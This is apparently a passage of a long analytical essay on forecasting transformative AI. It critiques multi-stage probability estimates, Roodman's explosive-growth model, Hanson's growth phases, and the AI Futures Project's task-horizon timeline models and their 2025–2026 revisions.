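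Even a strong correlation would not show that any reviewer had failed to assume success at the earlier stages, because an optimist and a pessimist could each give good conditional probabilities and still disagree in the same direction at every stage. The pattern does suggest that a general outlook influences answers to questions that look separate. If that outlook is wrong, a forecaster will probably make similar errors throughout the list, and when errors are related in this way, uncertainty raises the product.

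It also affects how to combine forecasts. Suppose one reviewer gives 90% for each of two stages and another gives 10% for each. Averaging their answers for each stage and then multiplying the averages gives 25%, while multiplying each reviewer's answers and then averaging the products gives 41%. The second method keeps each person's answers together, so it is better when some people give higher probabilities than others at every stage.

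### The opposite mistake

A long list of alternative routes can push a probability towards one just as a long list of requirements can push it towards zero. Suppose someone thinks of ten ways to reach transformative AI by 2043 and gives each a 20% chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 89%.

But suppose all ten routes need cheap computation, which has a 30% chance of arriving in time, and each route has a two-thirds chance of working if it arrives. Each route still has a 20% chance, but the chance that at least one works is only about 30%. Treating the shared obstacle as ten separate ones added the other 59 percentage points.

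People rarely write out this calculation. More often they say that there are many paths to AGI, which makes the mistake harder to notice because there are no numbers to check. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that a sceptic can't rule out a technology by showing that one path is blocked, but add that a promising path doesn't guarantee the technology will arrive within 20 years.

An appendix to their paper illustrates well how much a starting probability can depend on which list someone makes longer. They describe 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, and note that treating all 22 as equally likely would give a starting probability of 9%. They admit that listing two futures without it and 20 with it would have given 91%.

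### Three stages in the light of 2026

The estimate for the learning stage now looks too pessimistic for work that computers can simulate or mark. AI systems have reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, if METR is right, are already speeding up Anthropic's work. They learned mostly from huge collections of text and from problems that many copies could attempt at once, without needing decades of experience in sequence. Their success is much weaker evidence about jobs such as teaching children to swim, where practice is slow and mistakes are dangerous.

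The chance of low running costs also looks higher. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. Even a model that used a trillion parameters for every token and wrote 100 tokens a second would need only 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. This is well below 10¹⁶, the upper limit of the lowest of the ten levels that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered. They gave that level a 10% chance, but the figure should be much higher if systems built like today's can do most human work. A reader who gave it 50%, and divided the rest evenly among the other nine levels, would get about 52% for the whole stage.

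The main reason for caution is that a system may need many calls to a model, or many copies of it, to do one person's job reliably. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated in 2023 that a system making a thousand calls to GPT-4 every second could cost more than $100,000 an hour. Epoch estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If running costs fell at the same rate, they would drop by three or four orders of magnitude in six to eight years. But Epoch measured the computation needed for training, so its estimate is only weak evidence about running costs.

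Their forecast for chips was too low, at least so far. They thought it aggressive to assume that Nvidia's data-centre revenue would keep growing by 50% a year, which would have taken it from about $4 billion a quarter in early 2023 to about $15 billion by mid-2026. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) reports $89 billion. Revenue can grow faster than the number of chips when prices rise, so production has probably grown less than this. Even so, the lower levels of need now look very achievable. Treating the four lowest of the seven levels as certain would raise the production stage from 46% to about 58%. It can't rise much further unless the three highest levels also become more likely to be met, and those would need at least a thousand times as many wafers a year as Nvidia used in 2023.

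The next table shows how these changes combine for a reader who also becomes more confident about algorithms. The last two rows remove requirements that many other definitions of AGI leave out.

| Change, added to those above it | Product |
|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.4% |
| Learning stage raised from 40% to 80% | 0.8% |
| Running-cost stage raised from 16% to 52% | 2.6% |
| Production stage raised from 46% to 58% | 3.3% |
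| Algorithm stage raised from 60% to 90% | 4.9% |
| No need for robots | 8% |
| No need for mass production | 14% |

The first four changes raise the estimate twelvefold but leave it below 5%. Dropping the requirements for robots and mass production brings the event closer to the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which covers only non-physical work and requires a commercially available system. The median expert in that survey gave its event a probability of roughly 27% by 2043.

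Most of the remaining difference comes from the five stages about regulation, war and other delays, whose probabilities multiply to 38%. As the authors say, these events would have less time to interfere if the technology arrived in the early 2030s. Raising the 38% to 70% would bring the product to about 26%. Someone who expects the technology only around 2040 doesn't have this reason to raise it, so their estimate would stay nearer 14%.

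## Roodman's growth model, which makes explosive growth almost certain

David Roodman, the economist who reviewed Cotra's draft, found explosive growth almost certain using a model with one variable, the size of the world economy, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got a result near zero by multiplying the probabilities of ten requirements. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman extrapolated from 12,000 years of economic history and found that output becomes infinite, with a median year of 2047. He doesn't believe this will literally happen. The model does not include AI, so anyone using it to estimate the probability of transformative AI has to supply the link between growth and AI separately.

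Most economists would expect world economic growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poor countries will eventually finish catching up. Roodman wanted to test this inside view against the long record of how growth has changed.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

An economy that grows by 3% every year doubles about every 23 years and never becomes infinite. The world economy's growth has instead sped up over the long run. Its earliest doublings probably took thousands of years, while the one that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

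A simple equation for growth that speeds up with size is

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is output, t is time, and a and b are constants. The growth rate is aY^b, which is constant if b is zero and rises with output if b is above zero.

To find out when Y becomes infinite, let X = Y^(−b), which shrinks to zero as Y grows without limit. Its rate of change is

dX/dt = −bY^(−b−1) × aY^(1+b) = −ab

So X falls in a straight line. It starts at Y₀^(−b), where Y₀ is output at the start, and reaches zero after

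1/(a b Y₀^b) years

Since aY₀^b is the starting growth rate, this equals 1/(b × the starting growth rate). If b is 1 and the economy starts out growing by 2% a year, the answer is 1/(1 × 0.02), or 50 years. The economy doubles after 25 years, again after another 12.5, then after another 6.25, and so on, so it doubles infinitely many times within 50 years.

In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates. They predicted that the population would become infinite in November 2026. The curve had fitted the past well, but population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

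### Adding shocks and fitting the model

Roodman's data on gross world product start in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, for a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and end at $73.6 trillion in 2019. A smooth curve can't represent shocks like the Black Death or the fall of Rome, so he added a random shock to the equation at every moment, and a constant rate at which the economy loses some of what it has built. Each shock changes the size of the economy and therefore how fast it grows afterwards, so one lucky invention can bring the takeoff forward by centuries.

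The model's mathematics resembles what financial economists use to price options. In his technical paper, *On the Probability Distribution of Long-Term Changes in the Growth Rate* (2020), Roodman chose the constants that made each figure in the record as likely as possible, given the figure before it. He estimated b at 0.55, which means each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by almost half.

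He then simulated alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In one of the first 20, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. When he ran 10,000 simulations, actual historical output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated outputs.

When the model starts from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, give or take 16 years. The chance that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but it made almost no difference.

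### What the tiny probability covers

With b above zero, a simulated economy either explodes or decays towards nothing. The 10⁻⁶⁹ is therefore the chance that bad luck pushes a $73.6 trillion economy into permanent decline. The fitted model does not allow growth to stay at 3% a year indefinitely, so 10⁻⁶⁹ should not be read as the chance of that outcome.

Roodman tested a version with no tendency to accelerate, and the data decisively rejected it. But hardly anyone thinks growth has been constant since the Stone Age. The serious alternative is that growth accelerated for a long time and then stopped accelerating, which his equation can't represent.

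The exponent means little. When Roodman used data back to 1 million BCE and yearly figures after 1950, the median explosion year moved by only 13 years, to 2060, but the probability of no explosion fell to about 10⁻¹³⁸. As he notes, none of these calculations includes the chance that the model has the wrong structure, and that chance matters far more to what anyone should believe.

Roodman compares the infinity to those in physics, which are signs that an equation has been used outside the conditions where it works. He concludes from it that if the long-run pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, though a finite one, most plausibly through AI. He also concludes that output could plunge, because a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. He wants the result to widen people's sense of what could happen and does not offer it as his own probability.

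### Old guesses and recent growth

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE. Historians' population estimates often copy or adjust earlier ones, and Roodman filled in most of the income figures before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population. In another version of the paper, Roodman (2020) admits that it "stretches the truth" to describe such output as observed. The table shows how the result changes with the data.

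| Data | Estimate of b | Median year of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 2019 (his preferred version) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with the oldest figures cut by 63% and later ones by less | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with the oldest figures raised 2.7-fold and later ones by less | 0.62 | 2043 |
| 1 million BCE to 2019 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| 10,000 BCE to 2000, using the economist Brad De Long's estimates | 0.52 | 2022 |

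Errors in the estimated size of ancient economies hardly matter, because even a threefold error is small beside a 46,000-fold rise. But this answers only part of the objection. Raising or lowering all the old figures together can't show whether growth sped up gradually or in bursts, because that information would come from the periods between the good estimates.

The last two rows count more against the model. With data up to 2000, its median year for the explosion was 2031. Adding another 19 years of data moved the median 16 years later, to 2047. With De Long's figures, the median was 2022, which has passed without an explosion.

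The formula shows that the projection went wrong by starting from too high a growth rate. For output to become infinite 28 years after 2019 with b at 0.55, growth in 2019 had to be about 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year, but growth had averaged about 3.7% since 2000. Starting from 3.7%, the formula gives a date of about 2069.

Roodman found the same problem when he predicted each figure using only earlier ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and all four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles of the predictions. The model does even worse on income per person, where the median simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE.

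Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that economists have no simple theory of why growth in rich countries has been so steady. In the standard models, growth is steady because the modeller assumes that technology and population grow at fixed rates. Population growth is a poor explanation for steady growth in the United States, where income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820 while population growth has fallen from 2.9% to 0.7%. This is a fair criticism of the standard models, but two centuries of steady growth in the leading economies is still evidence against his model, whether or not anyone can explain it.

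### How large the economy would have to become

Roodman accepts that infinite output is physically impossible and that energy from the sun and the earth's interior limits what people can produce. He also built a version of the model in which the economy uses up natural resources that slowly renew themselves. In that version, output takes off, then collapses to zero when resources run out, so accelerating growth doesn't have to lead to infinite output.

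The limit matters to a forecast of transformative AI only if it takes effect early. On Roodman's curve, growth passes 30% a year, the rate in Cotra's definition, in about 2040, when the economy is roughly 15 times as large as in 2019. At a steady 3% a year, the economy would reach that size by about 2110, so someone who expects ordinary growth to last another century can't claim that an economy of that size is impossible. A much better objection is to doubt that people could build the factories and power stations in 20 years instead of 90.

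### A few jumps instead of one curve

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of jumps. His *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) divides two million years into hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. Each phase multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. He thought this weakly suggested that a new phase might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. His first announcement of the idea, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), gave a doubling time of between one month and four years. The difference between these doubling times shows how little anyone can infer from two past jumps.

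Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that the industrial phase is clearly much shorter and faster than the earlier ones, and that either continuous acceleration or a new kind of growth could explain this. The errors in Roodman's predictions favour a new kind of growth. Growth was surprisingly fast in the 19th century and surprisingly steady later, as we would expect if the economy had moved into a new phase and stayed there. But a model with three phases, each with its own speed and starting date, can be made to fit almost any rising series.

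This account puts the next acceleration later, as a rough calculation shows. A rise of a few hundred times is about eight doublings, and the industrial phase has had between seven and ten so far. Two phases have therefore ended in about 25 doublings, which suggests an 8% chance of a jump with each new doubling. If output keeps doubling every 20 years, it will double four times between 2020 and 2100. The chance of at least one jump in that time is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%.

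The forecaster still has to judge whether AI would cause the jump or soon follow from it, which lowers the figure. For a model of this kind, Epoch AI's review gives 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100. Epoch AI warns that these figures depend heavily on the assumed distribution of waiting times, because allowing for very long phases puts the next jump much later.

Roodman and Hanson disagree mainly about whether growth is already accelerating towards the next explosion or is steady until something new happens. Growth over the last 60 years supports Hanson's view that it is steady. Their accounts of the distant future are closer, since Roodman notes that Hanson's jumps would also lead to a singularity if each phase kept being far faster than the last.

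### From explosive growth to AI

Epoch AI left Roodman's work out of its comparison because the work doesn't explicitly forecast AI. To derive a forecast from it, a reader needs some reason to think that AI can make growth explode and that AI would cause the predicted explosion.

Roodman explains the feedback with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles the first three, output doubles, but if it doubles technology too, output quadruples, because better methods make every worker and machine more productive. The economy then has four times as much to invest, which raises each input from two units to six and output to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

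Explosive growth requires labour to grow along with output. For most of history labour did, because more food meant more people. That link broke when richer families began to have fewer children, which explains the recent slowdown better than a run of bad luck does. AI that could replace workers would restore the link, since a richer economy can build more computers.

Davidson makes this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a 2021 report from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He finds that models designed to explain steady growth typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. He also argues that growth has sped up greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so it would be rash to rule out another speed-up.

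The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the result follows trivially from a delicate assumption. Once machines do all the work, output depends on capital raised to some power. If that power is even slightly below one, growth slows down, and if it is slightly above one, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite. These two cases correspond to b being below or above zero in Roodman's equation.

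The assumption doesn't have to hold as exactly when technology can improve too. Doubling the number of machines and AI workers should roughly double output, and better methods would raise it further. In Roodman's illustrative model, growth still explodes unless each doubling of technology makes research spending more than about 500 times less productive. Using American data from 1930 to 2015, he estimates that each doubling makes it about eight times less productive.

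But by Roodman's formulas, a loss that large reduces b in the illustrative model to about 0.1, which greatly delays the explosion. If growth starts at 3% a year, output then takes more than 300 years to become infinite, and even at 10% it takes a century. His date of 2047 depends on roughly constant returns to research, which he estimates have held over 12,000 years. A reader who thinks the last century is a better guide than that longer record can accept the argument about feedback and still expect no explosion before 2100, unless AI makes research much more productive than it has been recently.

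Another objection is that the tasks AI can't do would hold back growth. Suppose AI does 90% of all work at no cost, but the other 10% still needs people and nothing can replace it. Once everyone has moved to that work, output is ten times as high, and it can't rise further until people get better at the remaining tasks. Spread over 30 years, a tenfold rise is growth of only 8% a year. This could justify the superforecasters' low probability of 15% growth even if AGI arrives. The objection fails if AI can do everything, including physical work, so its strength depends largely on how soon capable robots follow capable software.

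Measured growth could also miss some of the change. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell stresses that real GDP is not a quantity, and that new goods complicate what it measures. De Long added an extra factor of four to growth between 1800 and 2000 to account for new and better products. If AI mostly creates things that nobody could buy before, the official growth rate may be a poor guide to how much the world has changed.

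People can believe that AI would make growth explode without expecting this to happen soon. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who both worked on forecasting at Epoch, expect AGI in 2045 or later and doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself. They are still convinced that explosive growth will follow, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes feedback loops that might take five to 20 years once AI can do a worker's job.

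These forecasters have to estimate when AI will arrive from evidence other than the history of growth. Roodman's work gives a forecaster a reason to raise her probability of explosive growth once AI can replace nearly all labour, because output accelerated when labour grew along with it. It doesn't bear on whether AI will get that far.

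## The AI Futures Project's models and their revisions

The AI Futures Project forecasts advanced AI from the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which an AI company automates all its coding early in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the model behind that date. The group has since replaced the model and moved its forecast dates later by several years, then earlier by several years.

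The original model forecasts a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers, each working 30 times as fast. A superhuman coder is far short of transformative AI, but the authors expected it to speed up AI research a lot.

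### From task length to a date

METR tests AI systems on programming and research tasks and records how long skilled people take to do them. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. In March 2025 the longest published 80% time horizon was 15 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The next step is to decide what horizon a superhuman coder would have. Nikola Jurkovic's median estimate was a month and a half of work, or about 250 hours, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes. Eli Lifland's was ten years, or about 16 doublings. He thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of six months on a company's real work, which would correspond to ten years on METR's tasks.

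Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every 3.5 months since the start of 2024. The authors chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9 months.

They also assigned probabilities to different shapes of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. These probabilities are for the trend without any help that AI gives to AI research.

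The shrinking doublings have an odd consequence. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less. The total time for all of them is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The first ten doublings take 26 months, the next ten take nine, and the infinitely many that remain take five in total. The curve therefore reaches infinity on a fixed date, as in Roodman's growth model, and here the date doesn't depend on how long a task AI could do at the start.

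With the authors' 4.5 months, the date is 45 months after March 2025, or December 2028. The table shows how long AI takes to reach three horizons on each curve, leaving out the model's other steps. The last row uses the top of Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon.

| Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months | 71 months |
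| 10 years | 73 months | 37 months | 168 months |
| 1,200 years | 104 months | 41 months | 366 months |

Raising the requirement for a superhuman coder from six weeks to 1,200 years delays its arrival by five years if the doubling time is constant, but by only one year if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. In the second case, Jurkovic and Lifland's large disagreement about the requirement had little effect on the forecast.

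The model then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better systems than they release. It also accounts for AI speeding up research along the way. Lifland thought AI was making algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 as it would otherwise have been, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Like the brain-emulation model, this one draws its inputs at random many times, and the median date was in 2027 for both authors.

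Lifland put more weight on another method, which starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems. It then adds time for AI to handle the further difficulties of real work, such as huge codebases, vague instructions and several projects at once. This gave a median of December 2028 with his inputs and 2032 with those of three professional forecasters from FutureSearch.

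### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of both methods. The main complaint was that the assumption of shrinking doubling times determined the result and had barely been justified. If AI's horizon in 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still have reached infinity in December 2028. That horizon is 60 billion times shorter, so AI would need about 36 more doublings to reach the same level. These would add 13 years at a constant doubling time, but with shrinking doubling times they delay Jurkovic's superhuman coder by only 15 months.

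*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues against changing the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. In the model, the doubling time depends on what AI can do, so a system with a much shorter horizon should also have a much longer doubling time. Under the model's 10% rule, AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years to double it.

This answers the charge of absurdity, but the result still depends on how much less time each doubling takes than the last, which nobody has measured. If the reduction is 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. At 8% it takes 56 months, and at 5% it takes 90. The original model fixed the reduction at 10%. Lifland added a range in May 2025 and later settled on a median of 8%.

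His main argument for shrinking doublings relies on METR measuring a task's length by how long people take to complete it. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and it could reach that horizon after a finite amount of progress only if the doublings became easier. This argument has a gap, because an AI could be better than people at very long tasks and still fail at more than 20% of them, which would keep its 80% horizon finite. The authors consider that less likely.

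The AI Futures Project also argues that long tasks mostly test the ability to plan and correct mistakes. A system that can plan a four-month project probably has most of what it needs for an eight-month one, while going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks takes more specialised knowledge.

Neither argument shows that the doublings were already shrinking at 15 minutes. Lifland's intuition is that the effect becomes substantial for tasks lasting weeks or months, and he admits that his curve is too aggressive for shorter ones. He kept it because he found no better curve that was equally simple. But he now thinks 45% was too low a probability for shrinking doublings.

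METR's data couldn't show which growth curve was right. titotal fitted two curves to the data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fitted almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months by then. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that people can draw many different curves through the data.

titotal also ran the model backwards from 2025 and found that it fitted the past badly. It implied that a few years earlier AI had made research slower than it would have been without any AI. The cause was a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, Lifland meant the gain from AI to be halfway, in ratio terms, between 0.1 and 7.5, so that research would go 1.87 times as fast. The code instead took the halfway point between 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Fixing this moved the median nine months later and made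 the curve with shrinking doublings fit the past much better, though the authors say that was luck.

A larger correction accounted for ideas getting harder to find as a field advances. The model had treated a lasting doubling of research effort as a lasting doubling of the rate of progress. Fixing this moved the median another 13 months later. With all the corrections, the first method's median went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

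The AI Futures Project calls errors of this size normal in such a young field, and points out that Davidson's takeoff model was also far off on important inputs. That is true, but it's a reason to trust all these models less.

### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model at the end of 2025. It forecasts an "automated coder", which could do the work of an AI company's entire coding staff. The main loop goes as follows:

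1. The company's researchers and AI systems write code and run experiments, up to the limit of the computation available for experiments.
2. How much they learn from each experiment depends on "research taste", meaning their skill in choosing experiments and interpreting the results.
3. What they learn makes the software more efficient, but each further gain takes more research.
4. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives effective compute.
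5. More effective compute produces AI that codes better and has better research taste, and the loop starts again.

The model uses METR's horizons only to estimate how much effective compute it would take to produce an automated coder. The forecaster decides what horizon the coder needs, then extrapolates the trend to that point. Horizons now depend on effective compute instead of the date, so they grow more slowly if companies run short of chips or money, and faster if AI helps with the research.

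After the automated coder, the model tracks how long AI takes to match the research taste of the best human researcher, and then what happens once people stop contributing. The outcome depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs, it improves slightly too slowly. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the one before, so progress towards superintelligence would also need more computation. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

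The new model's median trajectory reached a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old one had reached it in January 2027 if the doublings shrank and in September 2028 if they didn't, so the change was between three and five years. The authors divided the larger figure roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the company's computation and staff | 1 year |
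| Experiments limited by the supply of computation | 1 year |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from observing that 80% horizons had grown more slowly than expected. Almost all the rest came from facts and arguments that were available in April 2025. The old forecast was therefore wrong by years even given what its authors already knew, and its range was too narrow to allow for such errors.

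### How the authors adjust the output

The group's members don't report the model's output as their own belief. In April 2025 Lifland's preferred method gave December 2028, but he stated 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. In December he was glad he had made that adjustment. The new model gave late 2030 for the automated coder, and he moved that to the middle of 2032, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes again and partly because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

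Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, kept the model's median of about 2029 but widened the range on both sides. He had reasons to move the median in each direction. Intuitively, he expected events to follow *AI 2027* a year or two late, and he had private information suggesting earlier dates. But he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend, and replacing shrinking doubling times with constant ones moved his date to 2034.

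He also doubted that the faster growth in horizons since 2024 meant each doubling was taking less time than the last. Other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, including ones that nobody expects to reach infinity. A simpler explanation was that companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They can't keep increasing that spending so quickly once it makes up most of the cost of training.

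These adjustments are sensible, but they are as large as some of the differences the model was supposed to resolve. Lifland's adjustment added a year and a half to a forecast five years away. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about the new model contained substantial errors. To reduce confusion, they made the website show Kokotajlo's inputs by default instead of Lifland's. This moved the date shown to visitors about a year earlier, although the model hadn't changed.

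### The trend outgrows METR's tasks

More measurements should eventually show whether each doubling takes less time than the last. The next table gives the 80% horizon on each of the original model's two main curves, starting from 15 minutes in March 2025 and excluding any speed-up from AI.

| Date | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
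| September 2026 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| March 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| September 2027 | 25 hours | 340 hours |

After a year the curves are almost the same, and a constant doubling time of 4.1 months would also give a horizon of 1.9 hours. The curves differ clearly only at horizons of ten hours or more.

METR can't yet measure horizons that long. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by May 2026. Those figures are for a 50% success rate. METR had found that 80% horizons are about a fifth as long, so the limit for measuring them is probably around three hours.

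Longer tasks are expensive because METR has to pay skilled people to do each one to find out how long it takes. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up by 2027. People might then be unable to tell whether horizons were growing toward infinity or still doubling at a steady rate, a question that had changed his own forecast by five years.

It is also unclear how much a horizon on METR's tasks reveals about real work. For programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can sometimes complete tasks lasting months, but can complete only those lasting hours or days with 90% reliability. It adds that these figures depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

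Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to mark them. He compared the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend had implied. This is better evidence about useful work than any benchmark, though it covers only four months at one company. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

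The AI Futures Project had meanwhile looked for an input other than time horizons. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" for predicting when the automated coder would arrive. They didn't know what horizon it would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether each doubling would take less time than the last.

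The AI Futures Project now prefers coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Their method extrapolates the uplift minus one. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5, and doubling that repeatedly takes the uplift to 2, 3, 5, 9 and 17. The forecaster still has to choose the uplift that counts as an automated coder, but choosing 17 instead of 5 adds only two doublings. Their own choices of horizon had differed by six doublings. Uplift is hard for outsiders to measure, however.

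### The revisions of 2026

The group moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity (2026). The change was partly due to a new version of METR's horizon measurements. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier again and said it was somewhat more confident because of better methods and evidence.

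The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, when the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher moved to 2027. Lifland and colleagues recall that in August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. Such a system would also automate coding, so Lifland's expected date for automated coding was now at least two and a half years earlier than it had been in April.

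METR's estimate of a doubled pace was rough. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 is about 80% of a doubling, calculated as 2 to the power 0.8. By the same calculation, METR's range implies a speed-up from AI of between 1.2 and 2.4 times, and a speed-up at the lower end would be much less surprising than 1.7.

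If the figure of 1.7 is right, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, and the December 2025 model performed badly on the quantity its authors had worked hardest to improve. Their largest single change had been to reduce how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had exaggerated that effect because it had a bug and ignored diminishing returns. Correcting these errors was still right, since a model can have other errors that partly offset them.

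The error may lie as much in the measurements as in the model. Earlier in 2026 the blog Second Thoughts reported that, by the group's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted for that point. A swing from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it suggests that at least one of the estimates was poor or that they measured different things, though progress could have accelerated sharply since then. Naam's data from OpenAI also fit badly with such rapid acceleration, unless Anthropic is well ahead or faster research doesn't quickly lead to longer tasks.

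Zvi Mowshowitz thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November should have done so earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace of development, and he asks why anyone needed METR to confirm it.

### What the revisions say about the model

A large revision doesn't by itself show that a forecast was bad. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, and eleven months later he thought that even a superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Suppose a forecaster whose probabilities are accurate gives an event a 10% chance. If she later raises this to 50%, the event will happen in half of such cases. She can therefore expect to make that revision at most one time in five, since otherwise the event would happen more than 10% of the time, and a surprise with a one-in-five chance is unremarkable.

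Most of the shift to later dates in 2025 came from repairs to the model. The change in November 2026 came from an observation to which the repaired model had given a very low probability. Each version was therefore less reliable than its range of dates suggested. The current version's structure could still be wrong by several years in either direction, so anyone using it should widen its range to match.

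### Simpler extrapolations

A cruder forecast extends METR's trend with a constant doubling time and no feedback from AI research. If the doubling time is seven months, AI would reach Jurkovic's horizon of 1.5 months in early 2031 and Lifland's horizon of ten years in late 2034. If it is three and a half months, the dates are early 2028 and late 2029. This forecast leaves out almost everything the group worked on, but it gives much the same spread of dates as the group's successive medians, and readers can easily see that the spread comes from the choice of doubling time and horizon.

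Extrapolating revenue gives another crude forecast. In December 2025 the leading AI companies had combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Every earlier technology industry stopped growing long before that point, so the method assumes that AI is different. Kokotajlo still gives it some weight, and in August the group added revenue to its model as another way to set the requirement for an automated coder.

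The detailed model is better than these shortcuts at showing why a date would change if, for example, chip production slowed. But so far the extra detail hasn't made the dates more stable.

### What these models imply for 2100

Lifland's 90th percentile for automated coding was 2085, so he gave it at least a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. Both figures make transformative AI this century look very likely, but the trend in task length gives them little support.

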